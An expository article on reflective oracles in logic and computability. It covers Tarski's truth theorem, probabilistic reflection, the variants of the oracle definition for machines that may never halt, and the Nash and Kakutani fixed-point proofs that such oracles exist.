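Alfred Tarski's theorem on truth is the counterpart in logic of the diagonal argument for machines. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) states it for arithmetic: no arithmetical formula holds for exactly the code numbers of the true sentences. If one did, we could construct a sentence equivalent to the claim that the formula doesn't hold for that sentence's own code number, and the sentence would be true exactly if it was false.

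Fallenstein's device gives a complete truth predicate for ordinary set theory. A statement φ of ordinary set theory doesn't contain θ, so either every assignment makes it true or none does. φ and its negation are therefore both open conditions, and θ returns 1 for the pair (not φ, φ) exactly when φ is true. This doesn't conflict with Tarski's theorem, because θ is not part of the language of ordinary set theory. The theorem does apply to statements that contain θ, and for those the device can only rule out one of two incompatible statements.

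Fallenstein names Christiano's reflection principle for probabilistic logic as a main inspiration for this work, and Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also traces reflective oracles to it. Christiano developed the principle with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. The excerpt in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes two usual responses to Tarski. One is to talk about truth only in a richer language, which resembles the hierarchy of oracles. The other is to accept that sentences such as the liar are neither true nor false, but then nothing in the language can test whether a sentence is undefined in this way.

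Their alternative is a language that contains a symbol P for the probabilities of its own sentences. The principle is that if P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then P assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Yudkowsky illustrates this with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." The consistent probability is 0.3. If the system assigned probability 1 to the statement that this probability is exactly 0.3, it would also assign probability 1 to the sentence being false, and the sentence's probability would be 0. Instead, it assigns probability 1 to the statement that the value is above 0.2999 and below 0.30001, with a 30% chance that it is slightly under 0.3 and a 70% chance that it is slightly over.

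The liar machine with threshold 0.3 has the same numbers. It outputs 1 with probability 0.3, so the oracle always answers 1 at threshold 0.2999 and always answers 0 at 0.30001. At 0.3, it answers 0 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7. The two constructions differ in what the numbers mean. P is a single system of degrees of belief that obeys the laws of probability, so the probabilities of a sentence and its negation, for example, add up to 1. O(M, p) is only the frequency with which the oracle answers 1.

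### The cost of random answers

A reflective oracle never gives a wrong answer about a machine that halts, even when the machine's probability of outputting 1 equals the threshold in the query. But someone who already knows the two are equal learns nothing more about the machine from the oracle's answer.

Two machines can't rely on a borderline answer as a shared signal, because the oracle randomizes its answer to each query independently. If both query the liar machine at 1/2, they get different bits half the time.

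A program also can't use the oracle to apply a fixed rule for ties. Suppose the players in Matching Pennies could detect when heads and tails had equal expected payoffs, and always played heads when they did. If both were equally likely to play heads or tails, both would detect a tie and play heads, and the second player would then do better with tails. The equilibrium exists only because neither program can reliably detect a tie. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post considers the same limitation in probabilistic logic modest, since careful programmers already avoid testing whether two floating-point numbers (a computer's rounded decimals) are exactly equal.

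## Machines that may never halt

Let P(1) and P(0) be the probabilities that a machine outputs 1 and 0 when it uses the oracle O. If the machine always halts and outputs a bit, these add up to 1, so one number describes its behaviour. If it can run forever, they may add up to less than 1. For example, suppose a machine J makes no oracle calls, outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and loops forever with probability 0.2. At threshold 0.4, either answer can be justified. J outputs 1 less than 40% of the time, which suggests 0, but it also outputs 0 less than 60% of the time, which suggests 1. A machine that always halts and outputs a bit could not meet both conditions.

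The original two conditions cannot hold for every machine. Let R be the earlier machine that repeats the query (R, 1/2) until the answer is 0 and then outputs 1, and let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1. R outputs 1 with probability 1 if x < 1 and with probability 0 if x = 1. Since this probability is never 1/2, no x satisfies both conditions. The conditions therefore have to be weaker for machines that may never halt, and Fallenstein and others weakened them in four ways between 2014 and 2016.

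### Excluding machines that might loop

Fallenstein's first Turing-machine version of reflective oracles, from 2014, gave useful answers only about machines that, with any oracle, halt with probability 1 and output a bit. For any other machine, the oracle answered 0 regardless of the threshold.

R isn't safe, because it would run forever with an oracle that always answers 1. The actual oracle therefore always answers 0 when asked whether R outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. As a result, R always stops after its first call and outputs 1. Under the 2014 rule, 0 is still the correct answer.

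The rule also lets a single oracle call decide whether an ordinary probabilistic machine T, which makes no oracle calls, halts with probability 1. Let T′ run T and output 1 if T halts. If T halts with probability 1, T′ is safe and outputs 1 with probability 1, so the oracle answers 1 to the query (T′, 0). If T has a positive probability of running forever, T′ isn't safe and the oracle answers 0.

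The same trick can be used to decide whether an ordinary program halts on *every* input, a task for level 2 of the hierarchy of oracles. A machine picks a whole number at random, with every number having a positive probability, runs the program on that number, and outputs 1 if the program halts. This machine is safe exactly when the program halts on every input. Level-2 machines use what Wolfram Science calls a second-order oracle, also known as a double halting oracle.

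A double halting oracle is also enough to recognise every safe machine. M is safe exactly when, for every ε > 0, there is a number of steps T within which M outputs a bit with probability above 1 − ε, whatever the oracle. If there were no such T for some ε, each T would fail with some oracle, and a subsequence of these oracles would converge, query by query, to a limit. With the limit oracle, the probability that M outputs no bit within T steps would be at least ε for every T, so M wouldn't be safe.

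An ordinary program can do the check for a particular ε and T. M can reach only finitely many queries in T steps, so its probability of having output a bit is a polynomial in finitely many answer probabilities, and algorithms can decide whether such a polynomial stays above a given value. A program that tries T = 1, 2, 3 and so on, stopping at the first T that works, halts exactly when some T works for the given ε. A halting oracle can therefore decide whether such a T exists. A machine with this oracle can try ε = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, stopping at the first ε for which no T works. Every ε has a T that works exactly when this machine never halts, which is a halting question one level up.

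Even with this much halting power, the oracle avoids the diagonal argument because whether a machine is safe depends on its behaviour with all oracles, not just with O. Suppose the oracle instead had to answer 0 about any machine that might loop when using O itself. Let D query (D, 0), loop if the answer is 1, and output 1 if the answer is 0. If O always answered 0, D would always output 1, so the answer should have been 1. If O ever answered 1, D might loop, so the answer should always have been 0. Both cases are contradictory, so no such oracle exists. Under Fallenstein's rule, D is unsafe, so the oracle answers 0.

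The main text of the 2015 paper by Fallenstein and colleagues drops the halting test. It constrains the oracle's answers only for machines that halt with probability 1 when run with O itself. R then has a consistent solution at x = 1, where it never halts and so no condition applies to it.

The drawback is that the oracle's answers about a machine are completely unconstrained if the machine has even a slight chance of looping. If a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.999 and otherwise loops, the oracle may answer 0 at threshold 0.01.

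### Completed probabilities

Fallenstein had already found a better treatment in January 2015, after an exchange with Christiano. Fallenstein's *Multibit reflective oracles* treats every machine as if it always produced output and lets the oracle set the probabilities of any missing output.

For machines that output a single bit, the rule is as follows. For each machine M there is a number q with

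P(1) ≤ q ≤ 1 − P(0),

such that O(M, p) = 1 if p is below q, and O(M, p) = 0 if p is above q. If p equals q, the oracle may answer at random. The number q is M's completed probability of outputting 1, and 1 − q is its completed probability of outputting 0.

For J, q can be anything from 0.3 to 0.5. If q = 0.35, the oracle in effect assigns 0.05 of the looping probability to the output 1 and 0.15 to the output 0. If a machine halts with probability 1, then P(1) = 1 − P(0), so q must equal P(1) and the rule matches the original definition. R still has its solution at x = 1. R never outputs anything in that case, so q can be any number from 0 to 1. If q is above 1/2, the oracle must answer 1.

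When M may never halt, an answer of 0 still guarantees that P(1) is at most p. But an answer of 1 guarantees only that P(0) is at most 1 − p, so M may never output 1 even when the answer is 1.

An appendix to the 2015 paper proves, by a fixed-point argument, that oracles with such cutoffs exist. Fallenstein and colleagues write the upper bound as the probability that M's output is not 0, and they count running forever as "not 0". A similar expression in an appendix by Wyeth and colleagues, however, covers only cases where the machine halts with a different output.

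The January post applies the same idea to machines that write bits one after another and can't erase them. For each machine, the oracle has a probability distribution over infinite strings of bits. The probability it gives to strings that start with 101, for example, must be at least the probability that the machine's first three bits are 101. If a machine writes a 1 and then loops without writing more, the distribution must give probability 1 to strings that start with 1, but it can divide this in any way between strings that start with 10 and strings that start with 11, and do the same at every later bit.

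The January post reverses the usual meanings of the answers 0 and 1, so 1 means that the threshold is *above* the probability. This is easy to miss because the post first describes a query as the question of whether the probability is greater than the threshold. The reversal matters most for self-referring machines. Under the January convention, the liar machine's code behaves as the truth-teller, and vice versa.

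### Step reflective oracles and the looser version

Leike and colleagues use a weaker rule that has no cutoff:

- if P(1) > p, then O(M, p) = 1;
- if P(0) > 1 − p, then O(M, p) = 0.

The oracle may give any answer at every threshold from P(1) to 1 − P(0), and it may treat each threshold differently. For J, it could always answer 0 at 0.35, flip a coin at 0.4 and always answer 1 at 0.45, although no single q would produce those answers.

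Wyeth and colleagues call an oracle that has a cutoff for every machine a *step reflective oracle*. The graph of its answer probability against the threshold is a step that drops from 1 to 0 at the cutoff q. Every step reflective oracle also satisfies the looser rule, but not every oracle that satisfies the looser rule is step reflective. The two rules differ only on machines that may fail to output a bit.

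The table gives the answers each version allows about J, a machine that outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise loops forever.

| Version | Threshold below 0.3 | Threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 | Threshold above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First machine version (2014) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Main text of the 2015 paper | Any | Any | Any |
| Completed version, with a cutoff | 1 | 1 below q, 0 above q, any at q | 0 |
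| Looser version (2016) | 1 | Any | 0 |

The table simplifies the history. The 2015 appendix constructs an oracle with a cutoff but then states the looser conditions. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015), a talk about idealised predictors and agents, also gave the looser conditions a year before Leike's paper.

The same talk included a procedure that turns a machine M that may never halt into a machine N that halts with probability 1. N queries the oracle about M at threshold 1/2 and flips a fair coin. On heads, it outputs the oracle's answer. On tails, it takes the next step of a binary search, moving to threshold 1/4 if the answer was 0 or 3/4 if it was 1, then queries and flips again, continuing in this way until the coin lands heads.

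Suppose the oracle has a cutoff for M at q = 0.4. The answers along the search are the binary digits of 0.4, which are 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 and so on. N outputs the first digit with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, the third with probability 1/8, and so on. Its probability of outputting 1 is therefore 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/64 + 1/128 + … = 0.4, which is the completed probability.

Under the looser rule, the search can reach different limits on different runs. For example, if a machine always loops and the oracle answers every query about it with a fair coin flip, whatever the threshold, then each step of the search is a coin flip and the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Leike and colleagues define the completed probability as the average of this random limit, which here is 1/2.

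That average also depends on the search method. When asked about the same looping machine, a looser oracle may always answer 1 at thresholds whose denominators are powers of 2 and 0 at all others. A binary search then converges to 1, while a search that divides the interval into thirds converges to 0. With a step reflective oracle, every such search converges to q.

### A machine whose halting the oracle leaves open

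Let M be a machine that queries the oracle on (M, 1/2), outputs 0 if the answer is 1, and loops forever if the answer is 0. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, then M outputs 0 with probability x and never outputs 1, so it halts with probability x.

Under the looser rule, P(1) is never above 1/2, so the oracle is never forced to answer 1. If x were above 1/2, P(0) would be above 1/2 too, and the oracle would always have to answer 0, which contradicts x > 1/2. If x is 1/2 or less, neither condition applies, so every x from 0 to 1/2 is consistent.

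A step reflective oracle allows the same values. Its cutoff q must lie between 0 and 1 − x.

- If x = 0, the oracle always answers 0 at threshold 1/2, so q can be any number from 0 to 1/2.
- If x is strictly between 0 and 1, the oracle randomises at 1/2, so q must be exactly 1/2. This fits the upper limit 1 − x as long as x is at most 1/2.
- If x = 1, then q must be 0, and the oracle should have answered 0.

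So M may never halt, halt one time in ten, or halt half the time, and the oracle is reflective in each case. Neither M's code nor the oracle's answers about M at other thresholds determine which case holds. With q = 1/2, the oracle always answers 1 below 1/2 and 0 above it, whether M never halts or halts half the time. For instance, it answers 1 to the query (M, 0.4), even though M never outputs 1.

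One could instead call the oracle repeatedly on (M, 1/2) itself. A single 1 would prove that M can halt, but no finite run of 0s proves that it can't, because x might be very small. Asking the oracle about a second machine that runs M and outputs 1 if M halts doesn't help either because, as with ordinary programs, the oracle may answer 1 at threshold 0 even if the second machine never outputs 1. The 2014 oracle would have settled such a question about an ordinary program by answering 0.

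### A probability distribution for every machine

The probabilities P(1) and P(0) that a machine M outputs 1 and 0 may add up to less than 1, because M may never halt. Completion replaces them with q and 1 − q, where q is at least P(1) and 1 − q is at least P(0). A machine with the oracle can estimate q for any M by binary search, without finding out whether M halts.

The completed probability can depend on a machine's code as well as its behaviour, so two programs that both loop forever can have q = 0 and q = 1. Leike and colleagues write that a machine which runs another machine is completed in the same way, but their definition doesn't guarantee this. If L loops forever, a machine that runs L's code also loops forever, but its completed probability can differ from L's. To guarantee the same probability, the machine should query the oracle about L and sample from the answers, as N does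 above.

The main use of completion so far is in Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of predicting the next bit of a sequence. It combines the predictions of all programs and gives shorter programs more weight. Some of these programs run forever without giving a prediction, and no program can list exactly the ones that always give proper probabilities.

Fallenstein's 2014 oracle could handle machines that may never halt, but clumsily. A machine chose a random program and applied the halting test to it. If the program failed, the machine output zeros forever. If it passed, the machine output a 1 and then ran a version of the program that couldn't loop, whichever oracle it used. Discarding the failures then required conditioning on the first bit being 1. With completion, as Benya_Fallenstein points out, a machine can choose a random program and run it, and the oracle fills in the probabilities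 for any missing output.

Kusum uses step reflective oracles this way, with machines that predict one bit at a time. Multiplying the completed probabilities of successive bits gives a probability for every finite string. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds its hypotheses about whole universes by multiplying probabilities in the same way. Every program now defines a proper hypothesis, so a list of programs can serve as a list of hypotheses without removing the programs that loop.

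The class also contains a predictor that does almost as well as any of its members. If the shortest description of a hypothesis is k bits long, Kusum's predictor gives every string at least 2^−k times the probability that the hypothesis gives it. With an oracle of Turing's kind, the corresponding predictor isn't computable with the oracle that defines its class. A stronger oracle makes it computable but also enlarges the class, and the larger class's predictor isn't computable with that oracle either. With a reflective oracle, the predictor is one of the completed machines, so it doesn't need a stronger oracle.

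One of Kusum's examples is a sequence in which every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no computable pattern. One hypothesis predicts a repeat with certainty at even positions and copies the predictor's own forecasts at odd positions. A machine with the oracle can estimate those forecasts, so this hypothesis is in the class. It matches the predictor at odd positions, so its entire advantage comes from the even positions. That advantage can never exceed a fixed factor, however long the sequence, so the predictor's probability for the correct even bit must approach 1. Kusum cites a proof by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that the ordinary Solomonoff predictor can fail to learn this pattern unless one first rescales its probabilities to add up to 1.

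### Larger output alphabets

With two possible outputs, one cutoff is enough, because the completed probability of 0 is whatever remains. With three or more, the oracle needs a cutoff for each output, and the cutoffs have to fit together. Wyeth and colleagues therefore add the output symbol to the query. O_α(M, p) is the probability of answering 1 when the question is whether M outputs the symbol α with probability greater than p. The oracle is reflective if, for every machine M, there are numbers q_α, one for each symbol in the finite alphabet, such that:

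- the numbers q_α add up to 1;
- each q_α is at least the probability that M outputs α, and at most 1 minus the total probability that M outputs some other symbol;
- O_α(M, p) = 1 if p is below q_α, and O_α(M, p) = 0 if p is above q_α.

The upper limit in the second condition is redundant. If every other symbol gets at least its actual probability and the total is 1, α can't get more than the remainder.

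Suppose a machine outputs *a* with probability 0.2, *b* with probability 0.3 and *c* with probability 0.1, and loops with probability 0.4. Taken separately, the cutoffs could lie between 0.2 and 0.6 for *a*, between 0.3 and 0.7 for *b*, and between 0.1 and 0.5 for *c*. The three lowest cutoffs total 0.6 and the three highest total 1.8. The first condition rules out both choices, but it allows 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, for example, which add up to 1. The looser rule is hard to extend to this case because it has no cutoffs to constrain, and separate searches for *a*, *b* and *c* could give averages that don't add up to 1.

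Different machines sometimes need different sets of outputs, as when one player in a game has two possible moves and another has five. Wyeth and colleagues still use a single oracle. Separate oracles for each player would not work, because each would have to answer questions about machines that use the other. The completed probabilities must add up to 1 within each set of outputs, and the symbol in the query indicates which set applies. If the machine outputs a symbol from outside that set, the oracle redistributes the probability as if the machine had never halted.

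## Existence for a finite set of questions

A graph of the liar machine shows why a consistent answer exists. The machine M outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer to (M, 1/2), and x is the probability that this answer is 1. The horizontal axis gives x, and the vertical axis gives the probability of answering 1 that the definition of a reflective oracle requires, given M's behavior at that x.

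```
required answer
  1   ==========        /
               |     /
               |  /
 1/2           X
            /  |
         /     |
  0   /        ==========
      0       1/2       1    x
```

The required value is 1 when x is below 1/2 and 0 when x is above 1/2. At x = 1/2 the query is borderline, so the definition allows every value from 0 to 1, which gives the vertical segment. The slanting line shows where the required value equals x. The oracle is correct about M only where the graph meets this line, at the point marked X.

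A rule that requires the answer 0 (or 1) at equality fails because it removes the vertical segment, so the graph jumps from 1 to 0 and misses the diagonal.

The truth-teller's graph steps up instead of down. It runs along the bottom until x = 1/2, rises vertically and continues along the top, so it meets the diagonal at x = 0, 1/2 and 1. The graph for the machine that calls the oracle twice steps down at x = 1/√2 and crosses the diagonal there.

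A set-valued map sends each point to a set of points, and a fixed point of such a map is a point that belongs to the set it is sent to. The liar machine's map sends 1/2 to the whole interval from 0 to 1, so 1/2 is a fixed point. With several queries, the task is still to find a fixed point, but each required answer can depend on all the other answers, and a picture is no longer enough to show that one exists.

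### Two machines that ask about each other

The two programs from Matching Pennies are A = O(B, 1/2) and B = 1 − O(A, 1/2). By the earlier argument, each outputs 1 with probability 1/2, so a reflective oracle must return 1 with probability 1/2 on both queries, (A, 1/2) and (B, 1/2).

If the only allowed answers are 0 and 1, starting with any table of answers and repeatedly correcting the mistakes can cycle through the same tables without reaching a solution.

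| Answers about A and B | Outputs of A and B | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

Each row has exactly one wrong answer. Correcting it leads to the next row, and correcting the last row leads back to the top.

### Finite, closed and bounded sets

After Fallenstein posted a simplified form of Christiano and Taylor's Turing-machine oracle, Taylor suggested in a comment that it would help to consider a finite set of programs that are certain to halt. Such a set is enough to express the liar paradox and some problems involving several agents. Fallenstein and colleagues later proved the finite case separately, using nothing more advanced than Nash's theorem.

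The proof covers any finite set of queries that is also closed and bounded. A set is *closed* if the machines in it call the oracle only on queries in the set, whatever answers they receive. A set is *bounded* if there is some number B such that no machine in it makes more than B oracle calls in a run, whatever the answers.

The set containing only the liar machine's query (M, 1/2) is closed, with B = 1. The set containing only (A, 1/2) isn't closed, because A queries the oracle about B, but adding (B, 1/2) closes it.

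A closed set can contain many more queries than a machine makes in one run. For example, the machine that runs ten steps of binary search on its own code makes only ten calls in a run, but the thresholds depend on earlier answers, so it might use any of 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 thresholds. Its closed set therefore has 1,023 queries, with B = 10.

Some machines that halt with probability 1 don't belong to any set of this kind. A machine that flips a coin until it gets heads and calls the oracle after every flip has no bound on the number of calls it makes. A machine that picks a query at random from the list of all queries makes only one call, but any closed set containing it is infinite.

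### Turning the queries into a game

Suppose a finite, closed and bounded set contains n queries, (M₁, p₁) to (Mₙ, pₙ), and let xᵢ be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the query (Mᵢ, pᵢ). As before, adding up the probabilities of the answer sequences that lead a machine to output 1 gives a polynomial in the answer probabilities. Every machine makes at most B calls, so no xᵢ has a power above B. For example, a machine that asks two different queries and outputs 1 if the answers differ does so with probability

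x₁(1 − x₂) + x₂(1 − x₁) = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂.

The proof uses a game in which each query has a *main player* with two actions, 0 and 1. In the player's mixed strategy, the probability of action 1 is the probability that the oracle answers 1 to that query. The payoff of action 0 is always the threshold pᵢ, and the expected payoff of action 1 should be the probability that Mᵢ outputs 1.

If the game can achieve this, the player's incentives match the definition of a reflective oracle. In a Nash equilibrium, the player always chooses action 1 when the machine's probability of outputting 1 is above the threshold, because that action has the higher payoff, and always chooses action 0 when the probability is below it. When the probability equals the threshold, both actions have the same payoff, so the player may mix them in any proportion, as the oracle may on a borderline query.

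Giving action 1 the right payoff is difficult because a game's payoffs can depend only on the actions players take, not directly on xᵢ. A payoff of 1 whenever player i chooses action 1 has an expected value of xᵢ. But no payoff based only on that player's action can have an expected value of xᵢ², because the action is 0 or 1 and squaring either number leaves it unchanged. To get xᵢ², the game needs two players who each independently choose 1 with probability xᵢ, and a payoff of 1 when both do.

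Self-reference creates a problem even for machines that make a single call. Suppose the liar machine's main player also supplied the answer that the machine receives. Choosing 1 would make the machine output 0 and give the player a payoff of 0, while choosing 0 would give a payoff of 1/2. The player would always choose 0, so the oracle would answer 0 and the machine would output 1, making the oracle's answer wrong.

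Fallenstein and colleagues solve both problems by giving each main player B *copy players*, which supply the oracle answers used in the payoffs. For each term in the polynomial, action 1 adds the term's coefficient to the payoff if enough copies choose 1, and adds nothing otherwise. For instance, the term 3x₁²x₂ adds 3 if two copies of player 1 and one copy of player 2 all choose 1. A main player takes the copies' strategies as fixed when it considers changing its action, so the change can't alter the answers its own machine receives.

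### Forcing the copies to match

The copies must choose 1 with the same probability as their main player, but they have no incentive to do so yet. Each copy therefore plays a variant of Matching Pennies with its own *auxiliary player*. The copy earns 1 if it matches the auxiliary player and 0 otherwise. The auxiliary player earns 1 if it matches the main player and the copy doesn't, and 0 otherwise.

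Let x be the probability that the main player chooses 1, and let y be the probability that the copy does. If the auxiliary player chooses 0, it earns 1 when the main player chooses 0 and the copy chooses 1, which happens with probability y(1 − x). If it chooses 1, it earns 1 with probability x(1 − y).

Suppose first that x is strictly between 0 and 1. If the auxiliary player always chose 0, the copy would match it by always choosing 0. The auxiliary player would then earn nothing, and could earn x on average by switching to 1. If it always chose 1, the copy would always choose 1, and the auxiliary player could earn 1 − x by switching to 0. Neither is an equilibrium, so the auxiliary player must mix its actions. A player only mixes actions that pay equally well, so

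y(1 − x) = x(1 − y).

The term xy appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves y = x.

If x = 0, the auxiliary player earns y from choosing 0 and nothing from choosing 1. If y were above 0, the auxiliary player would always choose 0, and the copy would then do best to choose 0 as well, contradicting y > 0. So y = 0. Similarly, x = 1 gives y = 1.

So in every equilibrium, each copy has the same mixed strategy as its main player. Players in a Nash equilibrium randomise independently, so the copies act as independent calls to the oracle. The main players neither gain nor lose anything in these contests, so the contests don't affect their choices.

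The game has n main players, nB copies and nB auxiliary players, or n(2B + 1) in total. Nash's theorem guarantees that this finite game has an equilibrium. Using the main players' equilibrium strategies as the answer probabilities gives an oracle that is reflective on all n queries. The oracle can always answer 0 to queries outside the set, since no machine in the set makes such a query.

### Five players for the two-call machine

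As a small example, let M be the machine that calls the oracle on (M, 1/2) twice and outputs 0 if both answers are 1, and 1 otherwise. Here n = 1 and B = 2, so the game has a main player, two copies and two auxiliary players. The polynomial is 1 − x². The main player earns 1/2 from action 0. From action 1 it earns 1 − 1 = 0 if both copies choose 1, and 1 otherwise.

As in the earlier calculation for this machine, x must be 1/√2, which gives both actions an expected payoff of 1/2. The copies must also mix, so each auxiliary player must choose 1 exactly half the time.

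| Player | Probability of choosing 1 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Main player | 0.707 | 0.5 |
| Each copy | 0.707 | 0.5 |
| Each auxiliary player | 0.5 | 0.207 |

All the payoffs in this game are 0, 1/2 or 1, but its equilibrium involves irrational probabilities. This can't happen with only two players, because a two-player game with rational payoffs always has at least one equilibrium with rational probabilities.

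### Should repeated calls agree?

The construction would be much simpler without copies, and its first version had none. After Taylor's comment about finite sets, Fallenstein wondered whether the problem could be recast as finding a Nash equilibrium. Taylor replied with a game with only one player per query. *Probabilistic oracle machines and Nash equilibria*, a short post announcing a draft of the 2015 paper, traces the equivalence to that comment.

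In Taylor's game, a program that repeats a call within a run must get the same answer each time. Under this rule, the two-call machine's two answers would always agree, so it would output 1 with probability 1 − x instead of 1 − x², and the consistent value of x would be 1/2 instead of 0.707.

Fallenstein, in *All of Benya_Fallenstein's Comments + Replies*, liked the simplicity but objected that repeated answers would spoil the intended use. The oracle was meant for computers inside a world to consult, with the whole world, including the computers, modelled as a single program. Suppose two such computers play Matching Pennies. The first calls the oracle once to find which action has the higher expected payoff, and takes that action. The second makes the same call, learns from the answer what the first will do, and does the opposite. The second wins every game, so the first computer's method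 of choosing is no longer a good one.

Because the calls are independent, copying the question doesn't reveal the opponent's choice. The consistent answer probability is 1/2, so the two computers' answers differ half the time, and each computer wins half the games.

Taylor thought the problem less serious. The game only requires equal answers within a run of one program. The two players are different programs, so the oracle could give them different answers to the same question. A player in Matching Pennies also doesn't need to repeat a call, since one answer is enough to choose an action.

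This reply works if the players run separately. But in Fallenstein's model, one program simulates the world and runs both players inside it, so the two calls occur in the same run and would get the same answer. The 2015 paper also models the world this way, but makes all calls independent.

Fallenstein had also considered using a separate player for each occasion on which a program might call the oracle. Players for the same query might then have different probabilities, so one would have to look for special equilibria in which they agree. The auxiliary players ensure that players for the same query agree in every equilibrium.

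In 2017, Taylor studied a variant in which the oracle's answers to different queries can be correlated. *Finding reflective oracle distributions using a Kakutani map* relates this variant to correlated equilibria, in which players may act on a shared source of randomness.

### Finding the answers

Fallenstein and colleagues point out that their proof also gives a method, which is to write down the game and apply any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria. Taylor's first comment had suggested a more direct method, which searches through cases and solves polynomials in each. Each query either always gets the answer 1, always gets the answer 0, or is borderline. With n queries there are 3ⁿ combinations, and each one gives a list of polynomial equations and inequalities that a computer can check for a solution. For the programs A and B above, only one of the nine combinations has a solution, the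 one where both queries are borderline. Nash's theorem guarantees that at least one combination always has a solution, which the search alone doesn't show.

Both methods quickly become impractical. The ten-step binary search needs a game with 1,023 × 21 = 21,483 players, although a short argument by hand shows that the answers are 1 below 1/2, 0 above 1/2 and a fair coin flip at 1/2.

An algorithm that is fast in every case is unlikely to exist, because games can also be translated into oracle queries. Given a game with rational payoffs and two actions per player, one can write a program for each player that queries the oracle to find which action has the higher expected payoff. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the programs' behaviour is a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle is reflective on those queries. Finding reflective answers is therefore at least as hard as finding equilibria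 in such games. *Reevaluating Openended Evaluation of Large Language Models* cites a 2006 result by Daskalakis and colleagues that even approximating equilibria is hard in the worst case, except in two-player zero-sum games.

*Distributed Cooperation*, a later forum post, notes that one can approximate reflective oracles by computing equilibria, but an approximation may not itself be reflective. For example, if one rounds the oracle's answer probability for the two-call machine to 0.707, the machine outputs 1 with probability 0.50015. This is above 1/2, so the definition requires the oracle to answer 1 every time, which the rounded oracle does not do. An exact method has to store the probability as the positive solution of x² = 1/2, or in some similar form.

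The method also needs a limit on how long the machines run, so that a program can compute the polynomials exactly. The existence proof doesn't need this limit, so a machine may flip coins with no fixed time limit, as long as it halts with probability 1 and makes a bounded number of oracle calls. The answers exist for such machines, but no program can find them in general.

The earlier argument that no program can compute the oracle's answers also applies here, even to machines that make no oracle calls. For any program e, let M be the machine that flips a fair coin until it gets heads and then runs e for as many steps as there were flips. If e has halted with output 0 or 1, M outputs the opposite bit; otherwise M flips the coin once more and outputs the result. M halts with probability 1, and if e outputs a bit, the correct answer to (M, 1/2) is the opposite bit. Suppose a program P could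 find this answer for every e. Let e be the program that runs P on the M built from e's own code and outputs P's answer. The correct answer for that M is the opposite of the one P gives, which contradicts the assumption.

*Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes a computable variant that answers questions only about machines that stop within a time limit. The post sets one limit at the start for the whole chain of calls, which leaves finitely many queries. If the limit depended only on each machine's input, a machine could pass a longer input to the next machine at every call and so simulate a computation of any length. A commenter thought the existence proof was not yet rigorous but expected it to work.

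### Why finite sets are not enough

A complete oracle has to answer infinitely many queries. Even for a machine that flips one coin, there is a query for every rational threshold, and the machine that picks a random query can query the oracle about any machine.

Solving larger and larger finite sets and joining the results can fail, because the solutions may disagree where the sets overlap. The oracle for one set might always answer 1 about the truth-teller, while the oracle for a larger set always answers 0. Changing one of these answers to match the other can make answers about other machines wrong. Nash's theorem doesn't apply to the whole collection of questions either, since the game would have infinitely many players and some machines would need an unlimited number of copies. Fallenstein and colleagues instead treat all the answers as one point in an infinite-dimensional space, and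 use a generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that a consistent point exists.

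## Existence for all questions: the fixed-point proof

The general existence proof is a short appendix to the 2015 paper, and later work such as Kusum's still cites it. Fallenstein and colleagues define a set-valued map that sends each complete set of answers to its possible corrections. A set of answers that is among its own corrections is already right, so it describes a reflective oracle.

### Two lists of numbers

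The definition compares O(M, p) with M's probability of outputting 1, which depends on everything M might do in a run of unlimited length. The proof avoids calculating this probability by making it a second unknown. A candidate is a pair of functions:

- query(M, p) is a number from 0 to 1 for each query, the probability that the oracle answers 1;
- eval(M) is a number from 0 to 1 for each machine, intended to be M's completed probability of outputting 1.

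Nothing links the two functions yet. In some candidates eval(M) is 0.9 for a machine that always outputs 0.

The proof also counts each stage of a machine's run as a machine. A machine's code therefore includes its internal state, its position on the tape and the tape's contents, in addition to the usual rules. After one step, a machine has become another machine N, with its own value eval(N). Each code is still a finite text, so the machines still form a countable list.

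For example, call the liar machine L. It calls the oracle on (L, 1/2). If the answer is 0, it moves to a state L₀, which outputs 1. If the answer is 1, it moves to a state L₁, which outputs 0. (L also takes some steps to write its own code into the query, but these make no difference to the argument.)

### The map

The map f sends a candidate (query, eval) to a set of candidates (query′, eval′). The rules for query′ are those of a reflective oracle, with eval(M) in place of the true probability:

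- if eval(M) > p, then query′(M, p) = 1;
- if eval(M) < p, then query′(M, p) = 0;
- if eval(M) = p, then query′(M, p) can be any number from 0 to 1.

The rules for eval′(M) look only one step ahead.

| What M does next | eval′(M) |
|---|---|
| Takes a deterministic step to state N | eval(N) |
| Flips a coin, moving to N with probability r and otherwise to N′ | r·eval(N) + (1 − r)·eval(N′) |
| Halts with output 1 | 1 |
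| Halts with output 0 | 0 |
| Halts with any other output | Any number from 0 to 1 |
| Calls the oracle on (K, p), moving to N if the answer is 0 and to N′ if it is 1 | (1 − q)·eval(N) + q·eval(N′), where q = query(K, p) |

At a fixed point, the new values can equal the old ones, so the rules become equations that a single candidate satisfies. For the liar machine, these equations are eval(L₀) = 1, eval(L₁) = 0 and eval(L) = 1 − q, where q = query(L, 1/2). The rules for query then allow only q = 1/2.

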